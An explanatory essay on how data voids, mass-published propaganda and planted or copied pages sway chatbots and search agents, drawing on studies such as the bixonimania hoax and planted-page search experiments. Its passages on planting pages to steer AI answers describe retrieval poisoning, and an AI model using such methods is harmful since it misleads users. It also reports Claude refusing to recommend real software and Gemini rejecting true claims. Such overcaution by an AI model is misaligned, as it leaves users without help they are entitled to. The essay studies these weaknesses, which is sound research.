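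A paper can also be famous for its findings while few people write about its retraction. The ratio of text correcting a claim to text repeating it is therefore likely to be a better guide than fame. None of these studies settles how many debunks it takes, because none varied the number of debunks while keeping the number of pages that spread the claim the same.

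## What does search return when little reliable has been written?

Fact-checkers mostly write about claims that many people have already heard. A claim about a small town, a rare disease or something that happened an hour ago may have no debunking, so a search for it returns whatever anyone has published. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, called such gaps "data voids". *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes them as search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

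Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page consisted of entries that weather services and directories generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd also found only a handful of searches for the name in Bing's records for February 2018, and those were probably their own. Someone who wrote a few pages about the town could have put them on the first page of results with a small effort to raise their ranking.

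Those few pages would matter because they would make up a large share of the results. Ten new pages make up two-thirds of the material on a subject that previously had five pages, but only 0.1% on a subject that had 10,000. So in a data void, where there is very little competing text, a claim needs only a few pages to outnumber it and dominate a search.

### How voids arise

In a longer report in 2019, Golebiewski and boyd distinguished five kinds of data void.

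| Kind | How the gap arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reliable reports about it exist | Sutherland Springs, Texas, after a shooting in 2017 |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, surround it with their own pages and then promote it | "Crisis actors" |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term before searchers do | The former name of a disease |
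| Fragmented concepts | Opposing camps use different words for the same thing, so each search finds one camp | "Death tax" and "estate tax" |
| Problematic queries | Few people use the phrase except those with an extreme view | "Black on white crime" |

Legitimate reporting eventually fills breaking-news voids, so manipulators have to act first (Nieman Lab, 2019). In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a town that few people had ever looked up. Within hours, Twitter and Reddit users were trying to link the town, and then the gunman's name, to the far-left Antifa movement. They got the claim onto the first page of search results, and journalists began asking about it. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut the headline off after "Murders", so it appeared to state the rumor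 as fact.

New terms can take years to reach a wide audience. Conspiracy theorists began calling survivors and parents "crisis actors" after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and the phrase reached national news six years later, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019). In *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that people who promoted such terms built up material around them rather than trying to send readers to any single website, so a curious searcher would find what looked like many sources.

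Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google. The first site he reached belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd explain that hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles had used that phrase on web pages. News coverage of the murders later gave search engines other pages to return, and white nationalists responded by promoting a slightly different phrase.

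Some data voids arise without deliberate manipulation. In 2018, an image search for "CEO" returned dozens of pictures of white men. Golebiewski and boyd attribute this to who held such jobs, how photo agencies labeled their pictures and what users had clicked on before.

### From a share of the pages to the model's context

Suppose 44 pages match a query, of which 40 repeat a false claim and 4 correct it, and the ranking treats them all alike. If the search system gives the model ten of them at random, it leaves out 34. The chance that all four corrections are among those 34 is

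(34/44) × (33/43) × (32/42) × (31/41) ≈ 0.34.

About a third of the time, then, the model gets ten pages with no sign that anyone disputes the claim. If the system keeps only five pages, the chance rises to 61%. The table shows how the chance for ten results changes with the number of pages.

| Pages with the claim | Pages correcting it | Chance that ten results include no correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
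| 40 | 4 | 34% |
| 400 | 40 | 38% |
| 400 | 4 | 90% |
| 40 | 8 | 13% |

Having ten times as much text on both sides makes little difference, because the shares stay the same. In the last row, four extra corrections reduce the chance from 34% to 13% on the small subject, whereas on the subject with 440 pages they would reduce it only from 38% to 35%. A few accurate pages can therefore do a lot of good in a data void, just as a few false ones can do harm. Golebiewski and boyd recommend filling voids with good material, because deleting bad pages leaves a gap that new bad pages can fill.

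Any preference in the ranking changes these numbers. The chance of seeing no correction would fall from 34% to 13% if each correcting page were twice as likely as a page with the claim to take any open place, and would rise to 58% if it were half as likely.

Search can favor the pages that spread a claim partly because of the words in the query. People usually search for a claim in the words they remember, which are also the words on those pages. Accurate pages may use different words. For example, a dermatologist's article on dark circles won't mention a disease the dermatologist has never heard of, even if it contains everything needed to explain a patient's symptoms.

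*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied search programs that compare embeddings. The programs ranked documents higher when they were short, repeated the subject's name, had the relevant words near the beginning and matched the question's wording. When a document without the answer had several of these features, the programs ranked it below the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

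A planted page can easily have all those features, since its author can keep it short, use the expected question as its title and repeat the name in every sentence. A long investigation may not reach the claim until its tenth paragraph. The test used research programs rather than commercial search engines, which also weigh a website's credibility, but in a data void there may be no credible website to favor.

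### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a data void and filled it to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly discolored the eyelids of people exposed to too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and posted two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share work that hasn't been peer reviewed. The first blog post appeared in March and the papers in late April and early May.

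The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The title of the second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". Its methods section describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". For funding, the paper credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".

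Other signs take a little more knowledge to spot. The paper gives the wavelength of its blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, a range that goes from green to red. It also assigns participants to skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The reference list includes two articles about bixonimania dated 2023, the year before the team began publishing about it.

Chatbots nevertheless described the disease as real. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Perplexity also described the disease as real.

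These answers probably came from search, because the first blog post was only a few weeks old, and training a large model and preparing it for release takes months. The posts may also have reached the training text of later models, the route Osmanovic Thunström mainly wanted to demonstrate, but the April 2024 answers aren't evidence of that.

Some of the answers followed questions that named bixonimania, a term for which the hoax had no competing sources. But Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a description of pink eyelids first produced common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Each detail probably moved the search away from well-covered conditions and closer to the few pages that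 blamed blue light.

Very little text was involved. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had not run a mass campaign and had expected even the blog posts to have no effect because there were too few.

Some researchers repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Their article in the medical journal Cureus describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites one of the fake papers. This made circular sourcing possible, because a peer-reviewed article now appeared to confirm the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots treat bixonimania as more real, but she gave no comparison of their answers before and after it.

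Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after Nature asked about it. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second paper by the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, almost two years after posting it.

ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in 2026. Tangermann reports that one answer to Nature called the disease probably made up, and another a few days later described it as real. After Nature published its story on 7 April, several chatbots began to answer correctly. Because reliable coverage of the disease now exists, the experiment no longer works with that name.

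Nobody counted how often each chatbot repeated the claim, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate. But the cause of the errors is unusually clear, because any description of bixonimania must have originated in the material that Osmanovic Thunström's team wrote, whereas a false claim about a well-known disease could have come from many places.

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, that one page was enough for ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results to repeat his ranking when he asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Few people would ask about hot-dog-eating journalists by chance, but someone selling a little-known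 product can choose a question that its customers do ask.

### The Pravda network

A hoaxer can fill a single gap in reliable coverage with a few pages, but the Pravda network publishes on a much larger scale. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

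The American Sunlight Project suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing a claim so often that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" request intended to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

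In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 15 claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions |
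| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral, asking for a yes or no |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 33% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Both studies asked about the false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. NewsGuard's report gives the prompt "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes the ban. Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

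An unpublished NewsGuard figure supports this explanation. Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*, report that neutral or leading prompts produced a wrong answer "in around 16% of all cases". If this means 16% of the 300 answers to such prompts, the malign requests must have produced false answers about 69% of the time. If it means 16% of all 450 answers, they must have done so about 53% of the time. Either way, malign requests accounted for more than half of NewsGuard's false answers. NewsGuard's 33% therefore partly measures how easily a propagandist can get a chatbot to write propaganda, which is a concern, but a separate one from how often ordinary users are told something false.

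The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard's rules counted an answer as false if it repeated a claim while urging caution, but those of Alyukov and colleagues did not necessarily do so. NewsGuard's published rules count an answer that labels a claim as misinformation as a debunk, though Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from those they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard released neither its full list of prompts nor the results for each chatbot, so outsiders can't check how its analysts applied the rules.

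Timing may also have played a part. Walter and Muros note that chatbots do worse on new false claims and better once fact-checks appear. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, which had debunked those claims in early March. By late April, a chatbot that searched for them could have found NewsGuard's article.

The studies differ much less on how often answers linked to the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers (12%) linked to false Pravda stories, while 34 answers (8%) in the later study cited a Pravda site at all. NewsGuard's percentages imply 151 false answers, so most of them (at least 95) didn't link to a false Pravda story, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

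### A flood or a void?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They base this on the kind of question that led to the citations.

| Type of question | Example | Answers citing Pravda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad claims with wide news coverage | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 14 of 160 |
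| Narrow claims that matched Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 20 of 160 |

None of the network's millions of articles were cited in answers to the broad questions, where they competed with ordinary journalism. This is what one would expect if a claim's share of the search results matters more than the number of articles repeating it. However, the 96 answers covered only three broad questions, so the result is less conclusive than it may seem.

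The results are consistent with both a flood and a void, because a flood should have the most effect where hardly anyone else has written. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. That is a reasonable argument about its operators' intent. But if a chatbot cites a Pravda story because no other outlet covered the subject, the story has still influenced the search results, even if nobody planned it.

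Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In most of the others, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini's errors could have come from its training, from pages it didn't cite or from guessing. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the chatbots made up false answers, though they consider it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors.

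The study also provides less evidence than 416 independent answers would, because it asked each question 32 times. For three of the four chatbots, answers to the same question differed in only 3–4% of cases on average. Another 13 questions would have added more information than many more repetitions. Alyukov and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

Neither study can isolate the network's effect, because neither compared models trained with and without its articles, or compared answers to the same question with and without its pages in the search results.

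### Planted pages in a controlled search

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled search experiment of this kind, though not with Pravda articles. The researchers tested 13 recent models as search agents, which decide for themselves what to search for and when they have read enough to answer. The agents handled 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. A program between the agents and Google passed on real search results, but replaced one to three of the ten with invented pages that promoted a particular product or service. The researchers never put these pages online.

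The 13 agents recommended the promoted product in 13.4% of cases on average, but they differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases. Instructions hidden in a page had almost no effect. Pages that looked like ordinary evidence had more effect, especially when several agreed or cited one another.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of invented pages in tests with Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages appeared to come from separate, agreeing sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three, although the same researchers had produced all three and the second and third added no evidence. Showing the same source two or three times instead of once made little difference. The position of the pages among the ten results had no significant effect. The comparison between separate and repeated sources covers only one model,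 and the repeated page was of a different type from the others, which may explain part of the difference.

The experiment also assumed that the invented pages would reach the top ten search results. Getting them there is often the hardest part of manipulating a search on a popular subject, but it is much easier in a data void, where there may not be ten good pages to displace.

In another test, closer to a real void, Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons, known as skills, for the AI agent OpenClaw, and planted three pages about a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill in all ten scenarios and gave the exact command to install it. In the main experiment, planted pages had succeeded with the same model only 0.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training, because they search so little.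 If so, this would protect them on familiar subjects, but not on a newly invented product that their training couldn't have covered.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill all ten times. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the ten scenarios with only genuine search results, Claude was so cautious that it gave no useful answer to any of them. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw itself or its skills, although both were real.

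## When retrieved documents disagree, does the model side with the larger number?

In the search experiment by Chen and colleagues, planted pages succeeded about twice as often with Gemini 3 Flash when three seemed to agree as when there was only one. Other researchers have studied more directly how the number of agreeing documents affects a model, by choosing every document in its context.

As the earlier example of four pages against one showed, a model that simply sides with the larger number of pages will do well if the pages are independent and badly if most of them come from the same source.

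### The first findings

Early experiments mainly tested how models handle documents that conflict with knowledge from training. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first had eight models, including GPT-4, answer questions without any documents. ChatGPT then wrote a convincing passage for a different answer to each question. When that passage was the only evidence, the models readily adopted its answer. When they also saw a passage supporting their original answer, they tended to keep the original.

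In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a mixture of truthful, misleading and irrelevant documents. The models leaned towards the evidence that appeared more often, a tendency the researchers called "majority rule". They also favored documents that matched what they had learned in training, whether or not it was correct. The best-known model in the test was GPT-3.5, so these results describe an early generation of models.

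Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, credit both studies with showing that models tend to follow the majority. But a claim that appears in most of the documents usually has both more sources and more text supporting it, and a model could be responding to either. A model has a majority bias if it favors claims supported by more named sources, and a repetition bias if it favors claims that are repeated without a new source.

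### Separating supporters from repeated text

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each question was about an invented entity, such as a person, building or product. The model saw two tables that described the entity identically except for one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers invented the sources too, so the model could not rely on what it had learned in training or on a real newspaper's reputation. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favor an option based on its position.

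They first measured how much the sources mattered. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to answer A when neither table had a source, and again when both did:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources. If the probability rises to 60% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference for the government source is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers averaged the result over all the pairs.

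Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, and individuals (named people and social media users) least. Eleven of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available", and they tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Next, the researchers tested a government agency against social media users and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The table shows how much each change shifted the models' preference from the baseline of one user and one table.

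| Support for the social media answer | Named users | Times the table appears | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical tables from different users | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Having one user post the same table twice produced 89% of the shift that came from two users with a table each, even though the repeat added no new evidence. It also led all 13 models to favor the social media answer over the government's. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's answer, so the apparent majority bias was mostly repetition bias.

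However, the single table added only a username to a heading, which is a weak way to present a second supporter. A real second witness would normally give an account in different words, and the experiment didn't test that.

Yousif and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who gained almost as much confidence from four articles citing one economist as from four that each cited a different economist.

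Models generally chose repeated text without a source over a single table that had one. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the source labels still had some influence. Telling the models to assess credibility and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the bias but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Further training worked better, reducing the bias by up to 79.2% in one small model.

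### Different pages and reworded copies

The repeated tables were identical, whereas copies on the web often use new wording. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared reworded copies with different documents. The study's GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from web pages. To collect the passages, Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement and searched Google for both. Two language models then labeled which side each page took. The passages came without web addresses, dates or other source details.

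When four models were given all the web passages for a question, their answers agreed with the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. The models' answers may have already agreed with the majority before they were given the passages, so this doesn't show that the majority influenced them. Only 10% to 22% of answers changed after the models were given the passages.

A further experiment gave the models only documents that opposed their original answer, up to ten at a time. The documents were either all different web passages or all rewordings of a single passage, written by a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how often the models changed their answer.

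| Model | Different passages | Rewordings of one passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings changed more answers in every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points, but these differences are less certain than they look. Naphade used a random subset of 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of about nine points on each difference if we treat the two conditions as separate samples. The four results come from the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies would be.

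The different passages may have been worse. The labeling models rated three-quarters of all the passages as weak, and one example, supposedly evidence against the diamond industry, is just a reference to a journal article. Adding new passages can bring in irrelevant material like this, whereas rewording a relevant passage does not. The average question also had fewer than five passages on each side, so the models may have seen more rewordings than different passages.

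Among the answers that changed, different passages worked faster, taking an average of 1.3 to 1.5 passages compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. For Llama, rewordings worked better only once the context contained more than a couple of documents. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that models don't discount reworded copies as they should, but weaker evidence that copies influence them more than new sources do.

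Repetition had less effect when the context contained both sides. Naphade started some tests with one passage for each answer and then added more passages for one of them. The models changed their answers much less often, and in Llama different passages now had more influence than rewordings. Some smaller models still responded more to the rewordings in certain tests. A single opposing document in the search results might therefore weaken the effect of repetition as well as reduce the majority by one.

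Step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, Naphade asked for the reasoning only after the model had answered, and a model that compared the documents before answering might do better.

### How much of the news consists of copies?

Repetition bias matters more if search results often contain copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language news articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. A program divided the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if about 60% or more of their combined runs appeared in both.

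The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 groups of copies (7,550) involved only two outlets, while 165 involved more than ten. The researchers classified 150 linked pairs to find out why the articles matched.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated material | 22 |
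| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

The false matches came from shared standard text, such as login pages. Removing this text before comparing the articles raised the share of correct links in the checked sample to 97% but left the share of linked articles at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the classifications, but two of the researchers independently checked 100 pairs and agreed in every case on whether one text depended on another.

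The true share of copies is probably higher. The sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so it left out copies of many articles. The program also missed all 600 test articles that three language models had reworded. However, the figure describes news articles in general, not search results, and a search engine may remove some duplicates before passing pages to a model.

### One report or three copies

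Metales and colleagues then tested how copies affect a model's judgment of a claim. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, covering details such as where someone was born, and asked four models whether each was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They then added reports from invented news outlets, with copies that were identical except for the outlet's name.

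| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Five copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% |

Going from one report to three copies had a large effect on Llama and phi4, changing 52 of Llama's 80 answers from false to true and none from true to false. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, which left little room for an increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

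These percentages measure how many claims a model accepted, not how confident it was. If a model is slightly below the point where it answers "true", a little more evidence can change its answer to many similar claims at once. The jump from 6% to 71% therefore doesn't mean that Llama became 65 points more confident in each claim. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at almost the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence.

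When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both outlets and repetition. The Llama result is surprising because Schuster and colleagues had tested a Llama 3.2 model of the same size and found that a table repeated by one user changed its choices.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. Schuster and colleagues asked which of two conflicting tables was right, so even a weak bias towards repeated text could decide the answer. Metales and colleagues asked whether an uncontradicted claim was true, and the model could reject it. How a model responds to copies in one task evidently doesn't predict how it responds in the other.

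Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. When the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports, phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so the longer context doesn't explain its drop. Llama's acceptance fell to 40% in that test, so the longer context may explain its drop. Some of phi4's apparent drop came from answers that reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but with those answers excluded, phi4 still accepted only 61% of the claims with ten copies.

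Perhaps ten identical reports look less like ordinary news than three do. This could also explain why phi4 accepted 55% of the claims instead of 90% when the three identical copies carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, which normally write their own reports. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. Even if it is right, models would have little protection against copies reworded by an AI system, since both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly all the claims when the three reports were worded differently.

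### Telling the model about a common origin

Metales and colleagues also added a note saying that all the reports reprinted one agency story and counted as a single source. If a model used this note perfectly, three copies would have the same effect as one report.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Ten copies with the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
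| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting no claims even though it had accepted 64% based on one report. It also rejected the true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the story instead of using it to count the sources correctly.

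A table listing each report's original source, with no instruction on how to use it, had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then accepted 1% of the false claims. The table lowered acceptance to 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Llama, but phi4 stayed at 88%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded to notes that might have been wrong. It accepted every claim when three reports were worded differently, but only 36% when a note described those reports as rewrites of one story. A false note calling identical copies independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of the models. For a system meant to keep out false claims, rejecting too many claims is safer than accepting too many, but someone could falsely label reports as rewrites to make it reject accurate news.

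### Where repetition has little or no effect

Experiments on the illusory truth effect are simpler, because they repeat a single statement without conflicting documents. Griffin and colleagues adapted the method for GPT-3 in 2023. For a statement near the middle of a scale from 1 to 6, earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.54, compared with 0.26 in people. Earlier exposure didn't raise ratings of how interesting, important or cheerful the statements were, so GPT-3 wasn't simply giving higher numbers to text it had already seen.

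Newer models don't all behave this way. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four small models on the same 100 statements, with each model playing a social media user. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

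| Model | Truth | Importance | Cheerfulness | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Only Gemma showed a clear repetition effect that was strongest for truth. Qwen gave repeated statements higher scores for everything, especially importance, which suggests a general response to familiarity. Llama's increase for truth was tiny. GPT-5-nano showed no significant change for truth and rated repeated posts as less interesting.

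Schuster and colleagues' 13 models included the three open models in the feed experiment, and repetition changed the choices of all 13. Repeating a table can therefore affect which of two invented facts Llama 3.1 8B chooses, even though repeating a post barely changes the model's rating of it. The feed experiment also compared statements that had appeared five times with ones that had never appeared, so it can't separate the effect of the four repetitions from that of the first appearance.

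In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that models could largely discount an exact repeat. In some of their experiments, a calculator or a user supplied a possible answer to an arithmetic problem. They measured how much one message shifted the model towards that answer, then added a second. An identical second message from the calculator added little, as it should. A different message supporting the same answer had more effect.

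But the models also discounted messages that weren't repeats. If two sources are independent, the second message should shift the odds as much as the first. In nine models, the second message's effect was 39% to 71% smaller than the first's. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake made by the models in Schuster and colleagues' study, which gave too much weight to a repeated message.

Arithmetic differs from the other tests because a model can work out the answer itself, and the messages were short suggestions, not documents about a person or an event. Repeating the same source also made little difference in the search experiment by Chen and colleagues. The studies suggest that repetition bias is a common weakness of language models, but the same model can show it in one task and not in another.

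### Trained-in knowledge as a brake

Most of the large effects involved invented facts, which the models had learned nothing about. Metales and colleagues also tested claims that contradicted facts the models probably knew. Some of these claims were false, and others were realistic updates, like those needed when the world changes after a model's training ends.

| Share of claims accepted | False claim, no report | False claim, three copies | True update, no report | True update, three copies |
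| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi4 14B | 7% | 24% | 5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 31% | 6% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 16% | 6% | 11% |

When shown three copies of a claim, these models accepted 16% to 31% of the false claims about known facts, compared with 76% to 100% of those about invented people. Knowledge from training therefore protected considerably against false claims, but it blocked true updates to outdated facts just as well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of them. Wording the copies differently raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to 31% of false claims and 41% of true updates, but did not help it distinguish between them.

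The protection also depends on how well known the subject is. Jin and colleagues found that models relied mostly on documents for obscure subjects and increasingly on what they had learned for common ones. This agrees with what Yu and colleagues found for capital cities.

Resisting retrieved documents is harmful when the model has learned something false. Jin and colleagues took questions that ChatGPT had got wrong and gave it three documents containing the correct answer. On one set of questions, it kept its wrong answer in 51% of the cases where it followed either its training or the documents. When it had been right and the documents were wrong, it kept its answer in only 18% of such cases. Scoring problems may explain part of this difference, because ChatGPT's answers were wordy. Only 26% of its answers without documents matched the reference exactly, although on average they contained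 60% of the reference's words.

It is less clear whether larger models resist documents more. Naphade reports that they do, based on ten models tested on 100 questions. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because for a 70-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to those results predicts a shift about sixteen times as large as the one reported for Llama-3.1-70B.

What a model learned in training can also increase the influence of a false document. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they had already rated it fairly probable before seeing the evidence. A false claim that has spread widely may appear in both the training text and the search results, so the documents would match what the model had learned. Jin and colleagues found that models prefer documents that match their own answer, even a wrong one, and that preference would then favor the false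 claim.

### What forced answers leave out

Allowing only two answers in an experiment can exaggerate or hide an effect. Metales and colleagues repeated part of their test with "unsure" as a third option. With one report, phi4 labeled 33% of the false claims about invented people true and the rest "unsure". With three copies of the report, it labeled 96% true. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 11% true with one report, 59% with three copies, and 100% with three differently worded reports.

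Copies thus affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than the original test had suggested. When the model had to choose between true and false, it accepted most claims after one report, so copies could change fewer of its answers. Adding the third option showed that many of those answers had been uncertain.

Schuster and colleagues tried a similar option, "Can't be answered", which would have been a sensible response to two equally plausible tables without sources. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability of less than 10%, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. Adding the option left the ranking of sources unchanged in 11 models. The researchers added it only when comparing sources, not when repeating tables, so the results don't show whether repetition would also have made the models less willing to abstain.

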